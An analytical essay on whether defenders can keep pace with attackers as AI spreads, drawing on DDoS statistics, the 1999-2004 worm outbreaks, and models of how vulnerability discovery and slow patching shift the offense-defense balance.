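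Most attacks end within ten minutes, but the outage can last longer. Cloudflare warns that even a short burst can disrupt traffic routing and cause application failures that take hours or days to repair. Statistics on attack duration therefore understate how long the damage lasts.

### Who is attacked, and who has protection

The best data on victims are a few years old. *Birds of a Feather?* (Vetrivel, Noroozian and colleagues, 2023) used data from January 2020 to March 2021 to compare the targets in commands that operators sent to Mirai botnets with the targets recorded by honeypots that posed as amplifiers.

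| Where the attacked addresses were | Amplification attacks | Botnet attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband providers | 63.8% | 47.1% |
| Hosting companies | 14% | 32.4% |

Most victims of amplification attacks were on broadband networks, and many of these attacks are attempts by one player to knock another out of an online game. The researchers also looked at websites on the 100 hosting addresses attacked most often in the amplification data and the 100 attacked most often in the botnet data. Of the domain names they found, 96 percent in the amplification data and 88 percent in the botnet data were too obscure to appear in a standard popularity ranking. They then visited a random sample from each set. Of the 37 working sites in the amplification sample, 26 had to do with gaming. Small and medium-sized businesses were the largest group in the botnet sample, with 18 of 46. The samples are small,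 but the sites in them are very different from the famous victims.

The attacks were cheap. Vetrivel and colleagues cite 2020 prices of $48 for an hour and $134 for a day, and an estimate that an hour offline costs a business $61,000 to $67,000 in revenue. At the hourly price, that is more than $1,200 in lost revenue for each dollar the attacker spends. A small shop would lose far less, but probably still more than the attacker paid.

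There is much less data on who has protection. Cloudflare says its network protects more than 20 percent of the web, and Vetrivel and colleagues cite research showing that large web hosts increasingly use protection services. There seems to be no public figure for the share of attacked sites that had protection at the time. Free website protection also doesn't help a household under attack, which depends on its broadband provider for protection.

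### Protection by a few large networks

Protection became concentrated because the main cost is fixed. A network needs enough capacity for the largest attack it might face, however many customers it has. If Coelho's estimate of $1 million a month is right, a host with 1,000 customers would have to charge each of them $1,000 a month for capacity, while a network with a million customers could charge $1.

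This has greatly helped small sites that join a large network. Cloudflare's free plan gives them unmetered protection, and Google offers its service to news organizations, independent journalists and human rights groups, as Vercara's *Aisuru Ascending* explains. Smaller defenders can still help sometimes. Qurium's *A 50TB hug to Kloop Media* (2026) describes an attack that August on Kloop, an independent Kyrgyz news site under Qurium's protection.

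This protection makes sites dependent on a few companies. OVH was able to drop TCPShield, which left the servers TCPShield protected with one fewer network to rely on. A fault at a large protector can also take all its customers offline at once, as the attack on the shared DNS provider Dyn did to its customers. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) includes Cloudflare. Concentration can therefore reduce the total hours that sites spend offline while making the worst outages more severe.

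Concentration may also weaken the pressure to fix the causes of attacks. Networks already have little incentive to block forged addresses, and Vetrivel and colleagues think small attacks don't trouble broadband providers enough to change this. If a large protector absorbs an attack, the victim has even less reason to complain to the networks that sent it. This is an inference, and there is some evidence against it. More than 800 networks have signed up for Cloudflare's free list of attacking addresses, and outbound floods now give broadband providers their own reason to act.

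Those providers can trace Aisuru's traffic to particular customers, because the botnet doesn't forge its addresses. In an earlier study of Mirai that Vetrivel and colleagues cite, providers quarantined and notified customers with infected devices. Customers cleaned up 92 percent of the infections within two weeks, and only 5 percent came back within five months. Dobbins is more pessimistic about today's botnets, and told KrebsOnSecurity that a cleaned device generally gets infected again within minutes.

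### Small attacks that defeat large defenses

Capacity may not be enough even for customers of a large network. *Move Over, DDoS*, an Akamai report by Dummer, Rath and Birchard, argues that the largest floods are often simple and easy to filter, and that smaller attacks using many methods against many addresses do more harm. Its main example is a campaign against more than 20 financial institutions in the Asia-Pacific region in late 2024. The attackers first probed the defenses with low volumes of traffic. Several fully automatic services and on-site systems then failed under traffic well below their advertised capacity, and customers had days of trouble. Some institutions could not log in to their protection service to change its settings.

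Akamai has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells the dedicated capacity and expert staff that the three writers recommend, and at least two of them work in product marketing. They name none of the institutions or failed services and give no attack sizes. They also contradict themselves, first reporting a significant increase in attacks that are both large and sophisticated, then writing that sophisticated attacks are "almost never" large. They attribute much of the probing to AI without giving evidence.

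Still, other sources support parts of the argument. Dobbins reports that all the attacks observed from Aisuru and similar botnets used a single method, except for a few in which attackers seem to have hired additional services. The encrypted messaging service Threema, a customer of Nine, said the attackers in August were hard to stop because they kept changing their approach. Tornado VPS recovered only when an engineer stepped in, though the attack on it seems to have been simple. Corero disagrees about human involvement, because some bursts last only six seconds, which is too short for a person to react. Both views could be right, since automation is essential against a six-second burst, but people have time to help during a campaign that lasts for days.

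If Akamai is even partly right, attacks can succeed when the headroom ratio is well above one. The institutions in its example had bought enough capacity and still went offline.

### The best defender and the average defender

Conditions can improve for the best defender while they worsen for the average one. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare faced fewer attacks that could strain its network, although the total number of attacks grew. A small host without protection probably had a worse quarter, if attacks on unprotected targets followed the same pattern.

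A site's protection can also improve while its provider's headroom ratio falls. Cloudflare's ratio fell between 2024 and 2026, but a small site that joined its free plan during those years moved from a server that 100 Mbps of traffic could overwhelm to a network that had absorbed a 31.4 Tbps attack.

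## If defenders coped before, should we expect them to cope with AI?

Past success is some evidence that defenders will cope with AI, but defenders have not always coped. The largest protection networks kept absorbing record floods of traffic. Between 1999 and 2004, though, self-spreading programs called worms repeatedly overwhelmed companies around the world, and defenders took years to recover.

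### The argument from past stability

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that technology has often improved by orders of magnitude without a matching change in the harm people do with it. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who predicts that AI will shift the balance sharply.

The main example is the cost of computing, which has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. Viruses and ransomware persisted over that period but did not endanger a large share of the online economy. People in the 1970s would probably have expected a large change in the balance between attack and defense if they had been told that a lone criminal in 2020 could have more computing power than IBM had ever produced. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers roughly what one would expect from economic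 growth and the rising share of the economy that is online.

Two other series support the same conclusion. The rate of deaths in war from 1400 to 2013 varied enormously from year to year but had almost no long-run trend. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a million-fold, but biological attacks did not noticeably increase.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers and defenders are largely the same actors. Invaders have to hold the territory they take, and hackers have to secure their own systems. Because everyone needs to both attack and defend, a technology that makes attacking easier may change the balance of power very little.

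This argument fits states better than the people who launch floods. Wei Dai, replying to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered virus is not also a defender. The same is true of a teenager who rents a booter. Botnet operators do have devices and domains to protect, but this did not prevent the 2025 surge in attack size. Customers who wanted fast websites had paid for much of the capacity that absorbed the surge, and nothing guarantees a similar source of money for fixing software flaws.

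### Harm is a poor measure of the balance

Ben Stewart replied to Tabarrok that deaths in war depend on many things besides the balance between attack and defense. Castles favored defenders until cannons could defeat them, and machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders again in the First World War. That war was one of the deadliest in history, so a high death rate does not mean that attackers had the advantage. Stewart thought the balance had shifted over time, but agreed that these shifts may have little effect on how often large wars happen.

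The same objection applies to cyberattacks. People put less online when they cannot protect it, so losses can stay small relative to the online economy whether defense is easy or hard. Spending comes closer to measuring the balance, but the US military's budget covers only one defender and excludes spending by the companies and households that own most of the machines.

Harm can also stay flat while the balance between attack and defense shifts substantially. Cloudflare's headroom ratio fell sharply after 2024, but a count of outages on its network would have shown no change. This is probably the strongest reply, because it directly undermines the cyber data.

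### Disasters missing from the record

A record can also look reassuring because the worst events never happened, or left nobody to record them. In another reply to Tabarrok, the pseudonymous writer gwern gave the example of nuclear weapons designed to poison whole continents. Such weapons appear to be feasible, but nobody has had a practical reason to build them, and fewer than ten states could have considered it. Their absence from the death statistics is weak evidence about whether someone could use them.

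This bias is severe for events that could end civilization but much weaker for cyberattacks, because plenty of people would have survived to report a worm that did ten times as much damage as any before it. Near misses are a bigger problem, because a record of harm includes only the damage that was done. The fastest worm of the period, SQL Slammer, carried no destructive code. Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004) describes a study of what a well-funded attacker could have done instead, such as wiping disks and corrupting the software that starts a computer. Slammer's damage was limited partly by its author's choices rather than by the defense.

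### Is AI a different kind of technology?

Tabarrok accepts that AI could be unlike earlier technologies, but wants a lot of evidence for it. A commenter called finm suggested one way it could differ. If attack and defense speed up equally, neither side gains, but some steps in defense may take a fixed amount of time because people have to carry them out.

Suppose attackers need 300 days to build an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw, and defenders need 30 days to install the patch. Defenders finish 270 days early. If attackers become ten times faster, both sides take 30 days, and there is still no visible harm. Another tenfold speedup does a great deal of harm, because attackers then need only 3 days and machines are exposed for the other 27.

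AI could have a similar effect without being unprecedented, as long as it speeds up one side more than the other. Formal models such as *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* do not settle by themselves whether it will. The burden of proof therefore depends on which past change we compare AI to. Cheaper computing helped both sides, so it supports Tabarrok's expectation of stability. A sudden supply of exploitable flaws in widely used software, as in the worm era, is closer to what forecasters fear from AI.

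Another commenter, johnburidan, accepted that a balance tends to return in the long run but asked how long that takes and what damage occurs in the meantime. The worm outbreaks provide a rough answer.

### The worms of 1999 to 2004

A worm copies itself from machine to machine. On July 19, 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy). Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on January 25, 2003, spread far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) used traffic that reached monitored blocks of internet addresses to estimate that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red.

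At those rates, Code Red would take about 11 hours to grow from one machine to 359,000, and Slammer would take less than two and a half minutes to grow from one to 75,000. Slammer infected at least that many machines. Its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed its spread, but it still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The difference came from how the worms looked for victims. Code Red had to wait for each machine to answer. Slammer fit in a single small packet and sent copies without waiting, so only the bandwidth of the infected machines limited its spread. Most of its damage came from the resulting flood of traffic, which contributed to canceled flights and cash machine failures.

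Many networks began filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. The defense failed because so many owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls working at an investment bank that disconnected from the internet for a week to patch its machines against a worm. Such worms arrived every few months, and Healey estimates that they cost more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars from 1999 to 2004.

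### How much did the worms cost?

Healey's figure comes from *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a study of 24 cyber events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost them a combined $800 million or more. By its estimates, the events of 1998 to 2004 cost $293 billion, 82 percent of the total since 1998.

Johansmeyer acknowledges that the sources are weak, many of which are popular articles that repeat one another's numbers. The more expert estimates also conflict. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, compares figures from Mi2g and Computer Economics, two consulting firms that sold security services and did not let outsiders check their models. The table adds the estimates Johansmeyer chose and an early Computer Economics estimate for MyDoom from iTnews' *MyDoom rings up $4 billion in damage*.

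| Worm | Main way it spread | Mi2g | Computer Economics | Johansmeyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | Email | $8.75 billion | $8.75 billion | $15 billion |
| Code Red | Software flaw | $2.62 billion | $2.75 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Klez | Email | $14.89 billion | $0.75 billion | $18.9 billion |
| Slammer | Software flaw | $1.05 billion | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |
| SoBig | Email | $30.91 billion | $1.10 billion | $37 billion |
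| MyDoom | Email | $38.5 billion | $4 billion | $38 billion |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Using the Computer Economics estimates for Klez, SoBig and MyDoom, adjusted at Johansmeyer's inflation rates, would cut the 1998 to 2004 total from $293 billion to about $119 billion. That would still be 65 percent of all losses since 1998. The size of the worm losses is therefore very uncertain, but the later decline is less so.

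The table also weakens Healey's lesson. He says attackers in this period relied on vulnerability and hardly needed deception. Yet ILOVEYOU, SoBig and MyDoom, which account for about 60 percent of the $293 billion, spread mainly by tricking people into opening email attachments. Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Sasser, which exploited software flaws, account for about $11 billion, or 4 percent. (Johansmeyer's list leaves out Blaster, which also exploited a software flaw.) Microsoft's software made attachments dangerously easy to run, and Healey could call that a vulnerability too, but patches would not have stopped people from opening them.

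Even the high estimates support part of Tabarrok's case. Johansmeyer's figures for 2003, the worst year, come to about $67 billion in that year's dollars, less than 0.2 percent of world output. But this also shows that Tabarrok's measure is coarse, since a failure of defense serious enough to take a bank offline for a week would barely change it.

### How defenders recovered

In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo that put security ahead of new features, as Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) recounts. Microsoft then stopped feature work on Windows for two months while about 8,500 employees retrained and searched their code for flaws. MCP Magazine's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) reports a cost of about $100 million, which Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, thought was probably too low. Lipner later told Infosecurity Magazine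 (*Microsoft's Steve Lipner*) that the work was chaotic and the security team was barely ahead of the developers it was teaching.

The code seems to have improved. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) reports that Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for Windows Server 2003's web server in its first two years. The paper calls the early results encouraging but says it was too soon for firm conclusions. But the halt did more for future products than for software that customers were already running, and the Slammer, Blaster and Sasser worms all came after it.

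A change to existing machines probably mattered more. In August 2004 Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2, an update that switched on a firewall by default. A firewall blocks unwanted connections, so a worm often cannot reach a flaw even if the owner has not patched it. The security company Symantec saw a sudden drop in botnet scanning and thought the update was partly responsible, according to CRN's *Symantec*. The drop came while the number of worms aimed at Windows was still rising.

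eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* calls Sasser, from the spring of 2004, the last of the great network worms, although attackers did not slow down and exploits for later flaws often appeared within a day or two. Faster exploits did less damage once fewer machines were reachable. Recovery also got faster. A Microsoft employee quoted in eWeek's *Sasser* said it took 38 days after Blaster and five after Sasser. The Zotob worm arrived in August 2005, less than five days after Microsoft's bulletin. Schneier's *The Zotob Worm* reports that it crippled some networks but had no noticeable effect on others.

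Healey gives two further reasons for the end of the era. A security industry grew up, partly in response to Chinese espionage, and offered several layers of defense. Professional criminals and intelligence agencies also became more active, and they often preferred quiet intrusions to conspicuous worms. Attackers made that last change because quiet intrusions were more useful to them, so it wasn't a success for defenders. Johansmeyer's list would miss much of the resulting harm because it excludes attacks on single victims, however large.

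Recovery took about five years counting from Melissa in 1999 to Service Pack 2, or about two and a half counting from Gates's memo. Johansmeyer's estimates suggest it took longer, because three more outbreaks in 2007 and 2008 cost almost $39 billion. Losses over the next sixteen years totaled only about $24 billion. Lipner predicted in 2002 that the work would "probably take a decade". Johansmeyer leaves open why losses fell so far after 2008 and whether the decline can last in the slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026).

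That recovery might be harder to repeat with AI. The worms spread so widely because nearly all the vulnerable machines ran one company's software, but this also let that company protect most of them. AI can search for flaws in the products of thousands of makers, including some that no longer issue updates.

### Healey's forecast: vulnerability first

In July 2026 Healey predicted that AI would bring back something like the worm era. He expects AI systems to find tens of thousands of flaws, and defenders to struggle to patch them because they must test, approve and install each fix. He thinks attackers are already exploiting new flaws much faster than organizations can patch them.

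Healey gives an earlier example of the problem, Mayhem, which won a US government competition for automated hacking systems. It found nearly 14,000 flaws in a version of the Linux operating system and narrowed them down to 250 that were new. That took a dedicated team and a specialized supercomputer, but Healey argues that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable have made similar abilities available to everyone.

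Healey sees some hope in the long run. If AI finds the flaws in old software and people fix or replace it, what remains could be much safer. AI companies might also protect their customers under what he calls an "umbrella". This protection would at first mainly help the best-funded organizations and those that can buy it from a large AI company. It would often not cover industrial equipment, hospital devices and home routers.

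The umbrella would also make other countries depend on a few American or Chinese companies. Healey notes that the US government briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a country could lose its protection for political reasons. He considers the eventual defensive gain speculative and gives no date for it, writing only that it would follow "a march through years of hell."

The worm era supports this order of events, widespread damage followed by better defenses. It is weaker evidence about the size of the damage, because most of the losses Healey cites came from email worms. His forecast also assumes that attackers will again want to cause conspicuous mass disruption. That seems plausible, because ransomware gives criminals a reason that worm authors lacked to hit many targets.

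### Maschmeyer's forecast: detection beats deception

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (April 2026), Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers need deception to get into a system and manipulate it unnoticed, while defenders have to detect them. AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but poor at original deception. It therefore makes attackers faster without making their hardest operations more likely to succeed, while defenders gain both speed and accuracy. The defenders' advantage should be greatest at large organizations, which have more data for AI to analyze.

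Maschmeyer tests the theory on three recent cases:

- Xbow, an AI system, topped the rankings on HackerOne, a site where people report flaws, in June 2025. It had submitted nearly 1,000, but many were of a fairly basic kind.
- A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets in 2025. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the group broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes invented login details.
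- A small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The group needed more than 1,000 prompts, and human hackers had stolen over 15 times as much a month earlier.

The cases fit the theory but test it only weakly. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into, and a spy agency might be satisfied with a few successes at low cost. The amount of data stolen from Mexico depended on what the hackers found as well as on their skill. None of the cases involves Claude Mythos, and Healey cites an Anthropic test in which that model built eight exploits from known flaws within hours. He also cites a report that AI-written phishing messages now outperform those of human security testers, which counts against the claim that AI deceives poorly.

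The Slammer worm also shows the limits of detection. It wasn't designed to hide, and defenders detected it almost immediately, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Better detection helps against a spy who needs months inside a network, but it helps much less against an attack that finishes in ten minutes, unless the response is also automatic.

The two forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest. Healey agrees that AI will not make it easy to run long, secret operations against determined defenders. Maschmeyer agrees that small organizations will suffer more attacks, because criminals can use AI to run ordinary tools against many poorly protected targets. They disagree mainly about which attacks matter most and how long the wider damage will last.

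Maschmeyer's prediction also depends on both sides continuing to adopt AI, and on AI development not moving to a new kind of model without the weaknesses of today's. It also requires organizations to patch the flaws that AI finds. When Slammer spread in 2003, the patch that would have stopped it had been available for six months, but at least 75,000 machines still did not have it.

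## Does finding software flaws scale the way sending traffic does?

Finding software flaws does not scale the way sending traffic does. If attackers and defenders both double their bandwidth, a flood has the same result as before. If both double the share of software flaws they find, attackers may end up with more usable flaws or fewer, depending on how many the two sides had already found. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until owners install the fix, and absorbing a flood requires no such step.

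### Two different contests

| | Flood of traffic | Break-in through a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What runs out | Bandwidth and processor time, until the flood ends | Secret flaws, as defenders find them and owners install fixes |
| Can defenders pool their resources? | Yes, one network can absorb floods for millions of sites | Partly. One company can write a fix for everyone, but each owner has to install it |
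| Is one success enough? | No, the attacker has to keep sending | Often |
| Does the harm end when the attack stops? | Mostly | Often not |
| How fast can defenders respond? | Within seconds, automatically | Often in weeks or months |

A record traffic flood takes a huge number of machines, but Lohn notes that many particularly damaging attacks need no more than a laptop. A botnet also has to divide its traffic among its targets, whereas an exploit takes almost no effort to copy, so an attacker can try it on every machine that has the flaw.

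The 2017 breach at Equifax, a US credit reporting agency, illustrates several rows of the table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) recounts how the makers of a web development tool disclosed a critical flaw on March 6. Equifax finished patching within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on May 13, and Equifax did not notice until July 30. By then they had copied records on about 148 million Americans, and shutting down the application did not get the records back.

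The headroom ratio is a reasonable test for floods because it stays the same if capacity and attack size both double. Software flaws need a different test because their number is limited, and the result depends on what share of them each side has already found.

### Offense gains first, defense later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask what happens when both sides invest more in the same contest. They write the attacker's expected success as a function of the two investments, then raise both together. For zero-days, their formula is:

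expected zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose a piece of software has 10 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find one, they have probably found different ones, and attackers hold 0.9 zero-days (flaws that defenders haven't found) on average. If each side finds five, attackers hold 2.5. If each finds nine, the average is back to 0.9, and if defenders find all ten, it is zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

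Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land warfare. A wall along half a border does little because the invader can go around it, but doubling the spending closes the gap. Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

Defenders gain in the end only if the number of places to attack is limited and they can cover all of them. Missile defense probably doesn't work that way. If an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, and the ship fires one interceptor at each with an 80 percent chance of hitting, two missiles get through on average. With 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, 20 get through. To stop them all, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, and the interceptors would get in one another's way.

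Software is more like the border than the missiles as long as the number of flaws is limited. But developers keep adding code, and new code brings new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect a decisive defensive advantage only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than developers add new ones. AI speeds up both the search for flaws and the writing of code that contains new ones.

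### A toy model with slow patching

The formula is easier to use with shares. Suppose attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of all the flaws. Defenders miss a share 1 − x of the flaws that attackers find, so the share of all flaws known only to attackers is x(1 − x).

This assumes that every machine gets the fix as soon as defenders find the flaw. Now suppose that a target has not installed the fixes for a share s of the flaws that defenders have found. Attackers can then also use some of the flaws that both sides know about:

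usable flaws = x(1 − x) + s × x²

The results below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Share each side finds (x) | Everything patched at once | 20% of fixes not installed | 50% of fixes not installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 25.2% | 49.5% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 20% | 50% |

With instant patching, raising x from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the attackers' usable flaws by almost two-thirds. If 20 percent of fixes are missing, the same improvement in searching cuts them by only 16 percent. If half are missing, every increase in x gives attackers more usable flaws.

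A published fix also helps attackers work out where the flaw was. If they could turn every fix into an exploit, they could use unpatched flaws they had not found themselves. At x = 0.5 with 20 percent of fixes missing, this would raise their share from 30 to 35 percent.

Averages can also make defenders look safer than they are. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has a 99 percent chance of finding each one. On average, attackers find about one flaw that defenders miss, but the chance that they find at least one such flaw is 63 percent. If a single flaw is enough to get in, defenders have to find nearly all the flaws before they benefit much.

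### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

In the toy model, x is also the chance that defenders have found any given flaw that attackers know about. Researchers have measured something similar, the rate at which one party finds a flaw that another already knows about. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites data from the research organization RAND in which this rate ranged from under 1 percent over 90 days to about 40 percent over fourteen years. Both figures are below 50 percent, so on a simple reading, both sides are in the range where more searching helps attackers.

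That reading is shaky. RAND attributes the low rates partly to the two sides looking for different flaws with different techniques. If so, a low overlap does not mean that either side has found few flaws. The data also predate today's AI tools.

AI could increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would favor defenders. In the extreme case, if both sides' tools found exactly the same flaws, attackers would know of none that defenders didn't, and could get in only where defenders were slow to patch. The overlap between the flaws that different AI systems find is therefore one of the most useful things to measure.

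### Steps that do not speed up

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the same contest over time. Defenders must find each new flaw, which then joins a queue for patching. Meanwhile, attackers gather around the flaw, and each one attracts others. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they work through the patching queue.

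In their main example, AI doubles the capabilities of both sides:

| Rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defenders finding flaws | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Before the change, attackers use each flaw 34 times on average. Afterward the average has no upper limit, because attackers multiply faster than defenders find flaws. Enormous numbers of attackers use the few flaws that defenders take a long time to find.

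The result depends on doubling the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave. If both rates doubled, the growth in attackers would be 0.30 and the average would stay finite. So the danger again comes from the steps that don't speed up, and in this example the bottleneck moves from patching to finding flaws. Cosandal and colleagues also try a version in which attackers gradually lose interest, and in that version the average always stays finite.

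The slow steps are more likely to come after discovery. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI makes reports of possible flaws easy to produce, while the people who check the reports, review fixes and release them remain scarce. If an AI system produces 1,000 reports, 100 of them describe real flaws, and each report takes an hour to check, then the project needs 1,000 hours of checking, or ten hours per real flaw, even if producing the reports takes no effort. Open-source projects struggle most, because their capacity to review reports does not automatically grow with the number they receive.

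Owners then have to install the fix, and according to Lohn, installation has often taken much longer than writing the fix. An update can require downtime or break something, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Adding bandwidth is much less likely to cause such problems.

Making flaws easier to find also doesn't lead to a matching rise in break-ins, because attackers have other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which 20 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22 percent with abused login details and 16 percent with phishing.

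### A hundred different tries or a hundred copies

An attacker can flood a target using identical machines because their traffic adds up, but identical attempts to break in do not accumulate this way. Lohn (2026) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that if a target's defenses stop one copy of a worm, they will typically stop all the others. AI could change this by making each attempt different.

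If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Repeating the same attempt a hundred times leaves the chance at 1 percent, because the copies all succeed or all fail together. Attackers have been able to automate copying for decades, so AI would help them by making their attempts more varied.

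Defenders can respond with more layers of defense, such as passwords, firewalls and software that looks for unusual behavior. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, then:

chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Two layers that each fail 10 percent of the time give the 1 percent chance used above. Adding two more of these layers reduces it to 0.01 percent per attempt, so the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is only about 1 percent. Attackers would need 10,000 attempts to get that chance back to 63 percent. Doubling the number of layers therefore offsets a hundredfold increase in attacks, which is why Lohn is fairly optimistic about defense at large scale.

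An attacker that learns is harder to stop. Suppose there are 15 layers and each fails 5 percent of the time. An attacker that starts from scratch after every failure would need about 3 × 10^19 attempts. One that can keep using each weakness it finds would get through after about 285 failed attempts on average. The defense then depends on noticing the failures. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection, and detection lets defenders repair everything the attacker has broken, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is still below 5 percent. Doubling the layers, the detection rate or the difficulty of each layer would reduce that chance to roughly 1 in 100 million.

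These results hold only if the layers fail independently, just as they hold only if the attempts differ. But one stolen administrator password may open several layers at once. Some services also have very few layers. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software that attackers could use directly against exposed web servers.

### Eighteen asymmetries

Lohn's 2025 analysis collects the advantages that scholars have claimed for each side.

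| Claimed advantages of defense | Claimed advantages of offense |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems | One success is enough |
| They can limit the damage and recover | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| They can observe their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every layer | Targets are easy to find |
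| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders must keep systems running reliably |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacking risks retaliation | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses in many places |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Many systems depend on a few components |

Some differences between attackers and defenders matter equally for floods and break-ins, such as the attacker's choice of time and target. Others matter much more for break-ins. For example, a defender can scan a gigabyte of its own software with a large AI model, while an attacker inside the network has to use a small model on the victim's machines or send data out, and either could give the attacker away. The defender doesn't have this advantage with open-source software, which attackers can study on their own computers.

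Defenders can also deliberately slow attacks down, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords or requiring a person to approve a large file transfer. Faster AI doesn't get an attacker past these delays. But if a company needs weeks to approve a security tool, attackers benefit more from rapid progress in AI because they can adopt new tools immediately.

AI could also spread expertise. Large companies are hard to attack partly because they employ specialists to configure their systems. Lohn thinks widely available expert-level AI could let every organization do this about as well, and that small ones might even become harder targets because they have less to protect. According to a summary of the analysis by CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does these tasks reliably and defenders keep up with faster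 discovery, but that outcome is "far from guaranteed."

### Organizations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone are more pessimistic about what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. Scaling models usually assume that both sides invest more, but these organizations may not. In the toy model, if attackers go from finding 10 percent of the flaws in a company's own software to finding 90 percent, while the company still finds only 10 percent, the share of flaws known only to attackers rises from 9 to 81 percent.

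Such organizations are common. In a 2025 UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone argue that most weak organizations have escaped serious attacks because there were too few skilled attackers to go after them all.

Suppose an attack on a small company costs $10,000 in skilled labor and has a 5 percent chance of bringing in $100,000. The expected return is $5,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, it becomes worthwhile, even though the company's defenses are no worse. AI could also let less skilled people carry out attacks and make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the threat of arrest.

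The history of traffic floods supports part of this argument, since cheap rented attacks hit many obscure websites that no skilled attacker would have spent a week attacking.

But reaching more victims does not always bring in more money. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, yet victims sent only about $250,000 to the payment address, or roughly a dollar per computer. WannaCry is good evidence that slow patching is dangerous and weaker evidence that cheap mass attacks pay. (The attackers' motive is still unclear, so they may not have cared about the money.)

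Murphy and Stone also doubt that these organizations could catch up quickly after a wave of attacks. The organizations would all be trying to hire from the same small pool of security specialists, and replacing old systems can take years. Equifax had the money and a security team, and an audit years earlier had recommended that it keep an accurate inventory of its systems and automate patching, but it had done neither when the attackers arrived.

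### What defenders can do that attackers cannot

Defenders see their own code before attackers do. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and got it fixed before the affected version was released. When developers remove a flaw before release, owners have no patch to install, so it doesn't matter how slowly they update. In the toy model, if defenders find 90 percent of the flaws before release and attackers later find 90 percent of what remains, attackers end up with 9 percent of the original flaws. If half the fixes had to wait for slow owners, attackers would have almost 50 percent.

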